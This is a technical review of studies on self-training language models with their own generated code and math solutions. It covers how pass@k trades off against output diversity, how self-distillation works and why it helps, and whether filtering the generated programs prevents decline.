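The even model fails ten times in a row with probability 0.7^10, or about 0.03. The uneven model solves nearly all of its five solvable problems within two attempts, and more attempts don't help with the others. The uneven model is the better choice for someone who takes the first answer, and the even model is better for someone with good tests and time for two attempts.

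The example does not include the number of different programs each model writes. Pass@k depends only on the chance of success on each problem, so a model that always writes the same correct program scores as well as one that writes fifty different correct programs. The uneven model might also write a hundred different incorrect programs for the five problems it doesn't solve.

Narrowing affects pass@k when it pushes the model's chance of writing a correct program for each problem towards 0 or 1. For example, a model might choose between one correct program and one broken one on each of two problems, picking the correct one with probability 0.6 on the first and 0.4 on the second. By the sharpening formula given earlier, five rounds of self-training at temperature 0.7 change these probabilities to 0.92 and 0.08. Average pass@1 stays at exactly 0.50, but average pass@10 falls from 0.997 to 0.79.

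### Fully correct output with no variety

In an early experiment, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) completely separated correctness from diversity. For *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, they trained a small language model on 10,000 logic expressions that evaluate to true, such as `not ( False and True )`. They then generated 10,000 expressions from the model at temperature 0.8 and trained a new model from scratch on only those. They repeated this for 50 generations, counting an expression as correct if it evaluated to true.

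About a fifth of the first model's expressions were wrong, but by the sixth generation every expression was correct. Meanwhile the expressions grew more alike, and by generation 39 the model wrote only one. The number of different expressions was a poor early sign of this, because it held steady for about ten generations while the expressions were already converging. It then fell to about 400 by generation 15 and below 10 by generation 21.

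The false expressions disappeared without a filter. Briesch and colleagues investigated why by changing the starting data. Models that started with only false expressions ended up writing only false ones. With an even mix, two of five runs moved towards true expressions within ten generations, one moved towards false ones and two stayed balanced. The loop therefore reinforced whatever was most common, as sampling at a low temperature should, and the output became correct only because the original data was correct.

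Losing diversity matters less in this task than in programming, because a model can keep passing the test by repeating one true expression, whereas a code model needs a different program for each request. Training only on self-generated data was also an extreme case. When the training set kept all earlier data and a tenth of each addition was fresh, diversity fell by 22% over the 50 generations.

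### Better first attempts, fewer problems solved

Self-training on correct programs can raise pass@k for small k and lower it for large k. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, found this with programs in a small language for transforming text. A task might show two full names and their initials, and the model has to write a program that also works on examples it has not seen.

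The starting model was Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on short programs in this language. In each of two rounds, the current model wrote programs for new tasks, an exact checker kept those that also worked on the hidden examples, and the next model trained on them. The table gives the percentage of tasks with at least one correct program.

| Tasks | Attempts | Before self-training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
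| Easier | 8 | 46.0 | 53.0 |
| Easier | 64 | 68.0 | 61.5 |
| Harder | 8 | 38.0 | 46.0 |
| Harder | 64 | 57.5 | 52.5 |

Each set has 200 tasks, so the losses at 64 attempts amount to 13 and 10 tasks. Strozzi ran the procedure four times, and each time the starting model solved more tasks at 64 attempts on both sets, by 6 to 15 tasks. Every self-sampled training program was correct, so broken examples can't have caused the loss. Self-training made the model succeed more often on many tasks it had solved occasionally, but less often on some it had solved rarely.

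The training programs themselves became more varied, with the average number of different correct programs per solved task rising from 2.79 to 4.05. This may be partly because a model that succeeds more often produces more correct programs to count. A varied training set therefore does not guarantee varied output. The result covers only one model, one tiny language and two rounds, though the earlier experiment with Gemma-2B on school mathematics had a similar result.

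*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trade-off developing during ordinary fine-tuning. As Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B were trained for ten epochs on 30,000 rephrased mathematics problems, pass@1 kept improving, while pass@4 and pass@32 tended to peak much earlier.

To see whether diversity was falling too, they drew 100 solutions from Gemma for each test problem and compared the final answers, the sequences of arithmetic operations and the embeddings of the full solutions. All three varied less as training went on, and the model's solutions to each problem increasingly followed a single line of working.

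Dang and colleagues suspect that overconfidence causes the drop in pass@k. Once a model gets its training examples right, it can still reduce the loss by widening the gaps between its scores, which has much the same effect as lowering the temperature. The model then also assigns higher probability to its top answers on new problems, even when they are wrong. The researchers reproduced the effect in a simple binary classifier, where pass@k fell while pass@1 rose.

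They also derived a limit on average pass@k for two or more attempts:

average pass@k ≤ 1 − (m² + v)^(k/2)

m is the average failure rate, and v is the variance of the success rate across problems. The uneven model in the example above has m = 0.6 and v = 0.16, so its limit at two attempts is 0.48, which equals its true score. At ten attempts the limit is 0.96, far above the true score of 0.50. The formula shows why uneven success lowers the score, but it can greatly understate the drop when k is large.

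Their remedy is to average two checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), one from the end of the first pass through the data and one from later in training. They set each parameter to the mean of its values in the two checkpoints. The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. Because it is a single model, running it takes no more compute than running either checkpoint.

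Raising the temperature also increased pass@k, but never to the averaged model's level, and it lowered pass@1. All the test problems were mathematical, so it is unclear whether averaging works as well for programs.

### Why another study found no consistent loss

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) tested four published models for the same decline and did not find it consistently. Three were trained with reinforcement learning, and the fourth, S1.1-7B, was fine-tuned on solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the change from each model's starting point, in percentage points, on two American mathematics contests.

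| Model | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@10 | AMC 2023, pass@1 | AMC 2023, pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −0.9 | +0.4 |
| DeepScaleR | +9.0 | +0.2 | +6.1 | −1.7 |
| II-Thought | +2.5 | −3.6 | +6.3 | +0.2 |
| S1.1-7B | +5.7 | +13.5 | +5.8 | +9.7 |

On a third contest, AIME 2025, pass@10 rose for all four. The results for II-Thought on AIME and DeepScaleR on AMC contradict Hochlehnert and colleagues' statement that pass@k fell only where pass@1 fell too. These exceptions are weak evidence of narrowing, because the contests have only 30 and 40 problems and the drop of 3.6 points is about one problem. DeepScaleR's AIME result is more suggestive. Its pass@1 rose nine points while its pass@10 barely rose, which may mean it became more reliable on problems it could already solve.

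The two studies also made different comparisons. Dang and colleagues followed small models through repeated training on a narrow set of problems and looked at up to 32 attempts. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared finished models with their starting points and stopped at ten attempts. Comparing only the start and finish misses any peak in between, and ten attempts may be too few to show a trained model losing its lead. Strozzi's trained model, for example, was ahead at eight attempts but behind at 64.

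The type of data matters as well. S1.1-7B, which improved most at ten attempts, learned from a teacher model that could supply solutions it had lacked. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 114,000 mathematics, science and coding questions, also with answers from DeepSeek-R1. The model gave fewer different answers as training went on, but pass@k did not fall either, and pass@16 and pass@32 only grew more slowly.

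The evidence therefore suggests that small models produce fewer correct programs after training for a long time on narrow data, but that there is little or no loss when a strong teacher supplies broad data. Self-sampled data doesn't always cause a loss either. Self-distillation raised pass@5 in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues described in the next section.

### Which stage of training removes the variety?

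*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces the loss of diversity through Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. The study tested the 7-billion-parameter versions on 15 tasks, with 16 answers to each prompt, and measured diversity mainly by embedding distance. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's diversity.

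| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think version, which reasons at length before it answers, was fine-tuned on 2.3 million solutions from two teacher models. The Instruct version was fine-tuned on a similar number of examples from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the versions to their training data, and advise against using only one or two teachers if variety matters.

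However, Instruct's developers started from the fine-tuned Think model rather than the original model, so its 38% loss is what remained after the broader data had restored some of the variety. This means later fine-tuning can undo part of a collapse. But the two datasets also differed in format and subject matter, so the experiment can't show how much the number of teachers matters.

The results on MBPP, a set of entry-level Python tasks, show that this loss of variety can occur with little drop in the number of correct programs. The structural distance in the table is measured only between the syntax trees of correct programs.

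| Version | pass@1 | pass@16 | Embedding distance, all programs | Structural distance, correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.9% | 54.0% | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| Instruct | 37.8% | 53.2% | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Think | 44.1% | 58.0% | 0.09 | 0.59 |

Instruct lost about three quarters of the original model's diversity, but with 16 attempts per problem it solved only four fewer of the 500 problems (0.8 percentage points). Think lost nearly as much diversity and solved more problems.

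More attempts might change the order. Going from 10 attempts to 16 added 3.1 points for the original model, 1.9 for Think and 1.5 for Instruct, so the original model's gap with Think was still narrowing when the test ended.

Some of the lost variety was worthless because it came from incorrect programs. The original model failed on about three quarters of its attempts, and its incorrect programs differed from one another and from the correct ones. Karouzos and colleagues estimate that 38% of the narrowing on MBPP remains when they count only correct programs. The averages in their table imply more, about 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think. Both figures are rough, since the models did not all solve the same problems.

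HumanEval is less useful here because between 15% and 30% of its text also appears in Olmo's training sets, and the paper gives the original model's accuracy as 1.6% in one table and 18% in another.

### How wording can stay varied while methods converge

A score based on wording would have missed most of this narrowing. On MBPP, embedding distance fell by 76% for Instruct and 69% for Think, while a score based on distinct n-grams fell by only 8% and 22%. In creative writing, Think's stories used a wider range of phrases, with the n-gram score rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but became more alike in content, with embedding distance falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

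The difference may come from how a model writes code. A program contains many small choices, such as variable names and the wording of comments, and few of them affect whether it works. One or two tokens may determine whether the program uses a loop or a formula. If the training examples use the same method with different names and comments, the model learns to keep varying the names but to use that one method. Such a model would write programs like the two running-sum loops in the first section.

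The structural distances fell too, so the narrowing on MBPP is unlikely to be an accident of the embedding measure.

### When narrowing costs correct programs

Less varied output does the most harm when users can make many attempts, when a problem is hard for the model, or when the model's most likely answer is wrong. The first two conditions usually occur together. Suppose training raises the chance of solving an easy problem from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowers the chance of solving a hard one from 0.02 to 0.005. With one attempt at each, the average success rate rises from 0.31 to 0.45. With 64 attempts at each, the model is almost certain to solve the easy problem either way, but its chance of solving the hard one falls from 0.73 to 0.27.

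A model may lose the most diversity on tasks it usually gets right, where varied output matters least. After fine-tuning, Think kept only 36% of the original diversity on school mathematics, where it got 92% of the answers right. It kept 54% on harder geometry problems, where it got 50% right.

Less varied output does more harm when a model's most common answer is wrong, because extra attempts keep repeating it. Karouzos and colleagues tested models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With 16 attempts, the original model gave at least one correct answer to 28.5% of the questions, compared with 19.6% for Instruct and 19.3% for Think. Taking the most common of the 16 answers made every version less accurate than taking a single answer, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

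A program can fit the visible examples and still be wrong. With 64 attempts, Strozzi's starting model found a program that fitted both visible examples on 79% of the easier tasks, but a correct program on only 68%. On the 11% of tasks that make up the difference, every program that fitted both examples was wrong. If the checker had used only the visible examples, it would have added those programs to the training set, and training on them would have reinforced the mistake.

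Generating many programs also helps only if the user can identify a correct one. In eight attempts, the starting model wrote at least one correct program for 46.7% of the easier tasks, but accepting a program that fitted the visible examples gave a correct result on only 34.1%. Without better tests, a user can't benefit from most of a varied model's rare successes, so a narrower model with a higher pass@1 is the better choice.

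Developers who plan more training have a stronger reason to preserve variety, because a filter can only keep correct programs that the model writes. Dang and colleagues saw a similar effect in mathematics when they continued training with reinforcement learning, which also depends on the model's own successes. A model made by averaging the weights of an early and a late checkpoint reached a higher pass@1 with less data than either checkpoint did.

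## When does training on its own output make a code model better?

Zhang and colleagues at Apple trained six language models on their own programs without checking that the programs worked, and all six got better at contest problems. Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained the most, with its pass@1 on LiveCodeBench rising from 42.4% to 55.3% after one round. In the unfiltered experiment by Song and colleagues, every model lost about 30% or more of its HumanEval+ score in the first round. Neither team checked the programs used for training, so the lack of checking can't explain why the results differ.

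### One unchecked answer per problem

Zhang and colleagues started with about 10,000 competitive programming problems and had each model answer every problem once. They discarded empty answers and one-line stubs but did not run any of the programs. They then fine-tuned each model on its own answers with the standard loss, and called the method simple self-distillation.

The sampling settings were unusual. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, they combined a high temperature (1.6) with strict truncation (top-k at 20 and top-p at 0.8).

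The table gives results in per cent on 131 LiveCodeBench problems published between February and May 2025. "Thinking" models write out long reasoning before they answer, while "instruct" models answer more directly.

| Model | pass@1 before | After | pass@5 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 | 16.2 | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 56.8 |
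| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 | 55.3 | 53.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 57.8 | 67.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 | 68.2 | 76.7 | 80.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 | 74.4 | 86.1 | 88.0 |

Training on its own output helped the model most on hard problems. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score rose from 84.5% to 91.0% on easy problems and from 18.3% to 33.6% on hard ones. Its pass@5 on hard problems rose from 31.1% to 54.1%.

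Zhang and colleagues take the pass@5 results as a sign that the models kept their diversity. That fits the four Qwen models, whose pass@5 rose more than their pass@1, but not Llama or GPT-OSS, whose pass@1 rose more. On an older set of 374 LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-OSS's pass@1 rose from 67.6% to 70.7% while its pass@5 fell from 83.4% to 82.1%, as would be expected if its outputs had become less diverse. A few other scores also fell, including Llama's pass@5 on easy problems in the newer set, which dropped from 76.7% to 73.3%.

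Llama and GPT-OSS were also trained differently. Llama's training samples were generated at a temperature of 0.8, which sharpens the distribution, and GPT-OSS's at 1.2 without truncation. The researchers tested GPT-OSS without truncation before training and with truncation afterwards, so some of its gain may come from the change in sampling rather than from the training.

The 12.9-point gain for Qwen3-30B-Instruct may be slightly inflated, because Zhang and colleagues explored sampling settings for this model on the same newer problems. It gained 8.5 points on the older set. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, however, gained more on the older set (11.4 points) than on the newer one (7.5 points).

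### Results outside programming contests

Zhang and colleagues also tested five of the models on other tasks, without further training. The table gives the models' percentage scores on HumanEval, in Python and in shell script, and on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, before and after self-distillation.

| Model | HumanEval, Python | HumanEval, shell | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 65.2 → 67.1 | 25.3 → 29.1 | 4.7 → 0.3 |
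| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 87.8 → 88.4 | 47.5 → 31.7 | 61.3 → 55.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86.0 → 87.2 | 41.1 → 38.6 | 85.0 → 84.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 95.1 → 94.5 | 51.3 → 50.6 | 77.3 → 78.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 94.5 → 95.1 | 52.5 → 50.6 | 91.3 → 90.6 |

The two larger models barely changed. Qwen3-4B-Instruct lost a third of its score on shell scripts, even though it had improved at contest problems. Llama often answered the mathematics questions with a block of code and no final number. The instruct models' training prompts had all asked for a Python solution in a code block, so Llama had probably overfit to that format. The same problem might explain Qwen3-4B-Instruct's shell result, but Llama's shell score went up.

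Two further tests covered predicting a program's output, where Qwen3-4B-Thinking improved from 39.5% to 49.6%, and general knowledge, where scores hardly changed for any model.

### Could a better temperature do the same?

Tuning the original model's temperature did not match the gain from training. Zhang and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen3-30B-Instruct's pass@1 stayed between 41.3% and 43.5% at every temperature they tested. The trained model scored 11.8 points higher than the best of these results.

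The lead over the best untrained setting was 5.8 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 2.2 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 1.1 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The 1.1-point lead is less than two of the 131 problems, and tuning the temperature accounts for about half of that model's small gain.

Changing the truncation might not have helped much either. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) finds that truncation improves accuracy only at temperatures higher than systems normally use, and that some models are more sensitive to temperature than others.

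### Why one temperature doesn't suit every token

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by dividing the positions in a program into two kinds. At a "lock", only one token is right, as after `if n ==` when the condition needs a particular value. At a "fork", several tokens are good, as at the start of a function that could use a loop or call itself. A low temperature helps the model choose the right token at a lock but makes it keep choosing the same method at a fork. A high temperature lets the model vary its method at forks but makes errors at locks more likely.

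Suppose the right token at a lock has a probability of 0.99 and ten wrong ones have 0.001 each. At a fork, three workable methods have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05.

| Temperature | Right token at one lock | Right token at 20 locks in a row | Second or third method at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Truncation reduces the conflict. At a temperature of 1.6 and top-p of 0.8, the settings used for Qwen3-30B-Instruct's training samples, only the right token remains at the lock. At the fork, the first two methods remain, with probabilities of 0.74 and 0.26. The second method has become more likely, but the third has been removed. Self-distillation can therefore make a model's usual methods closer in probability while removing its rarest ones.

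The untrained model could also run at these sampling settings, so they can't be the whole explanation. Training teaches the model the cleaned-up distribution, which the sampling settings at evaluation then reshape again. Without training, temperature and truncation can only keep the top few tokens and raise all the odds between them to the same power, while training can change the odds differently at each position.

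Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the benefit with a small artificial task. To succeed, the model must choose well at an initial fork and then pick the right token at each of three locks. Training on truncated samples raises the probability of the right token at each lock from 0.75 to 0.948. The model's best success rate rises from 8.3%, at a temperature of 0.64, to 13.8%, at a temperature of 2.09.

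At both settings, top-p leaves only the right token at every lock. The trained version does better at positions with several options because it can use a higher temperature without making errors at the locks more likely. At the fork, the chance of the right choice rises from 18% to 23%. The researchers designed the task to contain this conflict, so the result shows that the mechanism can work, but not how much it matters in real programs.

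Measurements on Qwen3-30B-Instruct fit the explanation. After training, the top-ranked tokens held more of the total probability, yet more tokens remained after truncation at higher temperatures. These measurements don't show whether the extra tokens led to correct programs.

### The three terms of the loss

Zhang and colleagues also rewrite the fine-tuning loss at a single position as three terms and a constant:

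loss = −log K + (1 − T) · H(p_S) + T · KL(q ‖ p_S,T) + constant

T is the temperature used to sample the training data, and S is the set of tokens that truncation keeps. K is the total probability the model being trained gives to S. p_S is the model's distribution over S alone, p_S,T is p_S after applying temperature T, and q is the distribution the training samples come from.

The first term removes the tail. If the kept tokens have a total probability of 0.95, the term is 0.05, and it falls to zero as their total approaches 1. Training lowers each discarded token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the scores of the most likely discarded tokens fall the most.

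The second term reshapes the distribution over the surviving tokens. H is the Rényi entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread. When T is above 1, the factor 1 − T is negative, so a more even spread lowers the loss. This has no effect at a lock with one surviving token, but at a fork it brings the surviving methods closer to equally likely. When T is below 1, as for Llama, the term sharpens the distribution instead.

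The third term keeps the model close to its starting point. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the model's distribution over the kept tokens has moved from the original one, so it is zero at the start of training. This penalty stops the second term from making all the kept tokens equally likely.

At a temperature of 1 with no truncation, the first two terms vanish and the third is already at its minimum, so the model has nothing to learn on average. Sumit and colleagues describe the same result, a zero gradient, for exact samples.

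None of the terms depends on whether the program works, so self-distillation can raise accuracy only if most of the tokens that truncation keeps are good. If the model's most probable token at a lock is wrong, training makes that mistake more likely. The method should therefore suit models that usually rank the right token first, though the experiments do not test this directly.

### Training on near-gibberish

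Zhang and colleagues tested how much the quality of the training programs matters by deliberately making them very bad. They sampled from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at a temperature of 2.0 without truncation, and trained the model on all of the output. About 62% of the answers contained no code that a script could extract. One sample began with twelve lines of sensible Python, then turned into a jumble of words from several languages.

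The final training loss was 11.29. If that is the average per token, the perplexity is about 80,000, which means much of the text was close to random. Even so, pass@1 rose from 42.4% to 48.1% and pass@5 from 53.5% to 64.0%.

The 48.1% score is the best of 100 combinations of training checkpoint and evaluation temperature, all scored on the same problems. Picking the best of so many scores inflates the result, probably by a point or two. But 62 of the 100 combinations beat the original model, and several neighboring combinations scored within about two points of the best, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The gain also depended on evaluation temperature, and at 1.3 the trained model scored below the original. All the tests used truncation.

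A strong model can therefore improve even when most of its training examples contain no code, let alone correct code. This is good evidence that correct examples are not the main source of the gain, but they may still contribute to it. About 37% of the answers contained reasoning followed by a block of code, and some of those programs may have worked. Comparing a copy of the model trained on the working programs with one trained on the broken programs would show how much correctness contributes.

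The result also raises a problem for the proposed explanation. If the training and evaluation temperatures simply multiply, the best setting here (2.0 × 0.9) should be equivalent to sampling from the original model at 1.8. Running the original model at 1.8 with the same truncation would show whether it also does well or whether the gain comes from something the product rule leaves out.

### A second team tries it on larger tasks

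In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested self-distillation on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from Python projects that a model solves by reading and editing files and running commands. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on two of its own attempts at each of 767 similar tasks, whether or not the attempts had succeeded.

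The share of problems solved rose from 44.2% to 47.0%, a gain of 14 problems out of 500 that could be due to chance. Sampling used a temperature of 1 and no truncation, so the theory of Zhang and colleagues predicts no gain on average. The result therefore only weakly supports their explanation, but it shows that a capable small model can train on its own unchecked attempts without an obvious loss.

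Light and colleagues mainly studied a different kind of self-generated data. After each attempt, their model saw the test results and wrote four short explanations of which decisions had been right or wrong. Trained on the explanations alone, it solved 49.2% of the problems after 20 updates, compared with 48.0% after 40 updates of reinforcement learning.

The model wrote new attempts and explanations as training went on, so the experiment resembles 20 very small rounds of recursive self-training. Accuracy did not collapse, but progress during training levelled off after about 20 updates. Light and colleagues suspect the explanations had become repetitive, because their entropy was falling. The test results gave the model outside information about its mistakes, which neither self-distillation nor the unfiltered loop provides.

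### Learning from its own data or a teacher's

The idea that a model may learn best from data like its own goes back at least to *SelfCodeAlign* (2024), in which Wei, Cassano and colleagues had a model write its own training examples and ran the code to check it. A base model, one not yet trained to follow instructions, improved more from data close to its own distribution than from a teacher's data. This method differs from self-distillation because the code was checked, so the result does not show that unchecked output is safe to train on.

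Light and colleagues found something similar with explanations. Qwen3.5-4B solved 49.2% of the problems when it learned from its own critiques, and 46.0% when a separate model, gpt-6-luna, wrote them. Explanations from a frozen copy of the original model also worked less well than those from the latest version. One possible reason is that unfamiliar text forces a model to change its style as well as its decisions.

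The results of Kuang and colleagues suggest that teacher models still have an advantage when they can solve problems that the student cannot. Training a model on its own output can make its existing skills more reliable, but it is a poor way to teach methods that the model would never write.

### Why did one set of models improve and the other decline?

The two unfiltered experiments differ in almost every setting.

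| Setting | Zhang and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | One | Five |
| Models | Six, with 4–30 billion parameters | Four, with 1.1–7 billion parameters |
| Training data | One answer to each of about 10,000 contest problems | 5,000 programs per round, from a fixed pool of prompts |
| Temperature for training samples | 0.8–1.6, with truncation for five models | Not given with the training set-up |
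| Training steps | 300 or 2,500 | 3,000 per round |
| Sampling at evaluation | Chosen for each model, temperature 0.7–1.1 | Temperature 0.8, top-p 0.95 |

The number of rounds cannot explain the difference, because Song and colleagues' models had already declined after one round. But Zhang and colleagues stopped after one round, so their gains might not last through five. In the example above, four more rounds at the same settings would bring the two remaining methods close to equal, at 0.54 and 0.46, but would never bring back the third.

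Researchers have tested sampling settings the most. In a search with shorter training runs, Zhang and colleagues sampled from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0. Without truncation, accuracy was highest when the training and evaluation temperatures multiplied to about 1.2. Truncation raised the best score to 49.7%. The settings clearly affect the size of the gain, but there was also no decline in the near-gibberish experiment or the test by Light and colleagues, even with very different samples. A poor training temperature does not seem enough to cause a collapse, at least in recent Qwen models.

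The evaluation settings are also an unlikely cause. Zhang and colleagues' trained models performed well at a temperature of 0.8 with truncation, even after training on near-gibberish. Retuning might have raised the scores of Song and colleagues' models by a few points, but it probably would not have doubled them.

Repeated passes over the data do not always harm the model either. With 32 answers in each batch, 2,500 steps would take an instruct model through its 10,000 answers about eight times, close to the ten passes estimated earlier for each round of the declining models. Zhang and colleagues started from a peak learning rate of 0.000005. A much higher rate, which would move the model further at each step, could do more damage in the same number of passes, but neither experiment tests this.

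The prompts are a more plausible explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on contest problems and then tested them on contest problems in the same format. Song and colleagues trained on programs with many failed imports, which probably matched their benchmarks less well. One round of self-training cut Qwen3-4B-Instruct's shell score by a third, which shows that self-training can badly damage performance on a different kind of task. It is not yet known whether this happened to the models that declined.

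Model strength may also matter, but this is untested. Stronger models should rank the right token first more often, which makes truncation safer, and they write fewer broken programs to imitate. However, the improvements do not simply increase with strength. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 12.7% on LiveCodeBench and gained 3.5 points, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking started at 66.1% and gained 2.1.

Swapping the models would separate these explanations. If Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B improved with Zhang and colleagues' recipe, its collapse in Song and colleagues' experiment would be due to the recipe rather than the model. Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct with Song and colleagues' recipe would test whether that recipe makes it collapse too.

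## Does checking the generated code before training stop the decline?

Checking helps when it keeps most broken programs out of the training set. Models have improved over two or three rounds of self-training when every new example had to pass accurate tests or start without an error. With looser checks, such as whether a program compiles, all the models in Song and colleagues' experiments ended up far below their starting scores.

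### How a filter changes the training data

Song and colleagues write r(x, c) for the chance that a filter accepts program c for prompt x. As before, p(c | x) is the probability that the model writes it. Among the accepted programs for that prompt, the share of c is then

q(c | x) = p(c | x) · r(x, c) / Z(x)

Z(x), the share of the model's output that the filter accepts, is the sum of p(c | x) · r(x, c) over all programs c.

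In theory, even a mediocre filter improves a model. Suppose 20% of a model's programs for a prompt work, and a filter accepts 90% of the working programs and 30% of the broken ones. Then 43% of the accepted programs work. If each subsequent model exactly reproduces the proportions in the accepted programs it was trained on, the same filter raises the share of accepted programs that work to 69% in the second round and 87% in the third.

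A filter cannot bring back a solution that the model no longer writes, because it only selects from code the model generates. A finite sample may also miss very rare solutions, and the filter cannot restore those either.

A filter that accepts everything changes nothing. The same goes for any filter that gives all the model's programs for a prompt the same chance of acceptance, κ. Since the probabilities add up to 1,

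Z(x) = Σ p(c | x) · κ = κ

q(c | x) = p(c | x) · κ / κ = p(c | x)

The accepted programs have the same mix of good and bad as the unfiltered ones. Song and colleagues use this result to warn against having a model filter its own programs. If the model's scores no longer separate good programs from bad ones, filtering by those scores doesn't change the proportion of good programs.

A self-filter is also provably safe if it stays close to a reliable external filter. If the two filters' probabilities of accepting any given program differ by at most ε, and the external filter accepts at least a share z of the model's programs, then the two distributions of accepted programs differ by at most 2ε/z, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap). With ε = 0.05, this limit is 0.11 if the external filter accepts 90% of programs, but 1.0 if it accepts only 10%. Small errors in a self-filter can therefore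 do the most damage when good programs are scarce.

### What each check can detect

Suppose the request is "return the largest number in a list", and a model writes this:

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The function compiles, runs and gives the right answer for `[3, 7, 2]`, but it incorrectly returns 0 for `[-5, -2]`. Only a test with negative numbers or a careful reading of the code would reveal the bug.

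| Check | Faults it can catch | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling | Missing brackets, bad indentation | Undefined names, failed imports, wrong answers |
| Running the file | Failed imports, crashes, endless loops | Faults in functions that nothing calls, wrong answers |
| Running tests | Crashes and wrong answers on the tested inputs | Wrong answers on other inputs |
| Asking the model | Missed requirements, bugs that the model can spot | Mistakes that the model takes for correct code |

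### Four filters, five rounds

Song and colleagues repeated their five-round experiment with two external filters and two self-filters. One external filter accepted any program that Python could compile. The other accepted programs with at least 50 tokens and a repetition rate of no more than 0.3. With each external filter, the model generated programs until 5,000 had passed.

The two self-filters each kept about a quarter of the 20,000 programs the model wrote. One kept the programs with the lowest perplexity. The other prompted the model to rate each program and compared the probabilities it gave to the words "good" and "bad". The table gives pass@1 in per cent after five rounds, with HumanEval+ first and MBPP+ second.

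| Filter | SantaCoder | StarCoder2 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Code Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1 / 29.4 | 27.4 / 49.2 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 28.7 / 38.8 |
| None | 7.3 / 1.9 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 13.4 / 21.4 |
| Compiles | 7.9 / 3.4 | 8.5 / 7.4 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 17.1 / 9.0 |
| Repetition and length | 6.1 / 6.9 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 8.5 / 9.8 | 11.0 / 13.2 |
| Lowest perplexity | 6.1 / 3.2 | 8.5 / 11.4 | 8.5 / 10.1 | 13.4 / 17.5 |
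| Model's own rating | 10.4 / 5.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 | 12.2 / 7.1 | 15.9 / 14.8 |

Every model finished below its starting score with every filter. Filtering by the model's own rating gave the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models, although the paper warns against self-filters. Its lead over the next best option was three or four problems out of 164, which could be chance, and it never gave the best score on MBPP+.

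StarCoder2 and Code Llama scored best on MBPP+ with no filter. StarCoder2 solved 65 of the 378 problems without a filter and 28 with the compile filter, while Code Llama solved 81 without a filter and 34 with the compile filter. Qwen2.5-Coder did much worse with the compile filter in round one, scoring 12.2% on HumanEval+ compared with 26.2% without a filter, but it did better with the compile filter by round five.

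The formula predicts the opposite. Every correct program compiles, so a compile filter cannot lower the share of correct programs for a given prompt. The harm must come from something the formula leaves out, such as over-training, programs in the wrong format or a shift towards easier prompts. The filtered code may also have been less varied. In Qwen2.5-Coder's first round, the training loss was 0.11 without a filter and between 0.03 and 0.05 with each of the four filters, so the filtered programs were easier for the model to predict.

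The compile filter removed many broken programs. Song and colleagues report that 89.8% of Qwen2.5-Coder's accepted programs ran in round five, compared with 33.4% without a filter. But this measure seems to count programs that stop at a failed import as having run. In a separate check of 500 compile-filtered programs, only 12.0% ran cleanly in round one and 11.4% in round ten. The 89.8% figure also equals the share of candidates that passed the filter, so it may not come from a separate measurement of the accepted programs.

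The self-filters don't test the theorem about accepting everything, because they rank programs and always discard most of them. Song and colleagues describe the model's own rating as a "rubber stamp" whose scores rose as the model got worse, but their tables report only its acceptance rate, which was 25% in every round. The rating may have failed simply because it did not pick out working code. In round five, 32.0% of Qwen2.5-Coder's top-rated programs ran, about the same as without a filter.

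Another drawback of ranking by perplexity is that it favours the programs the model is already most likely to write. If 60% of the answers to a prompt use method A, keeping the most probable quarter could leave only answers that use A.

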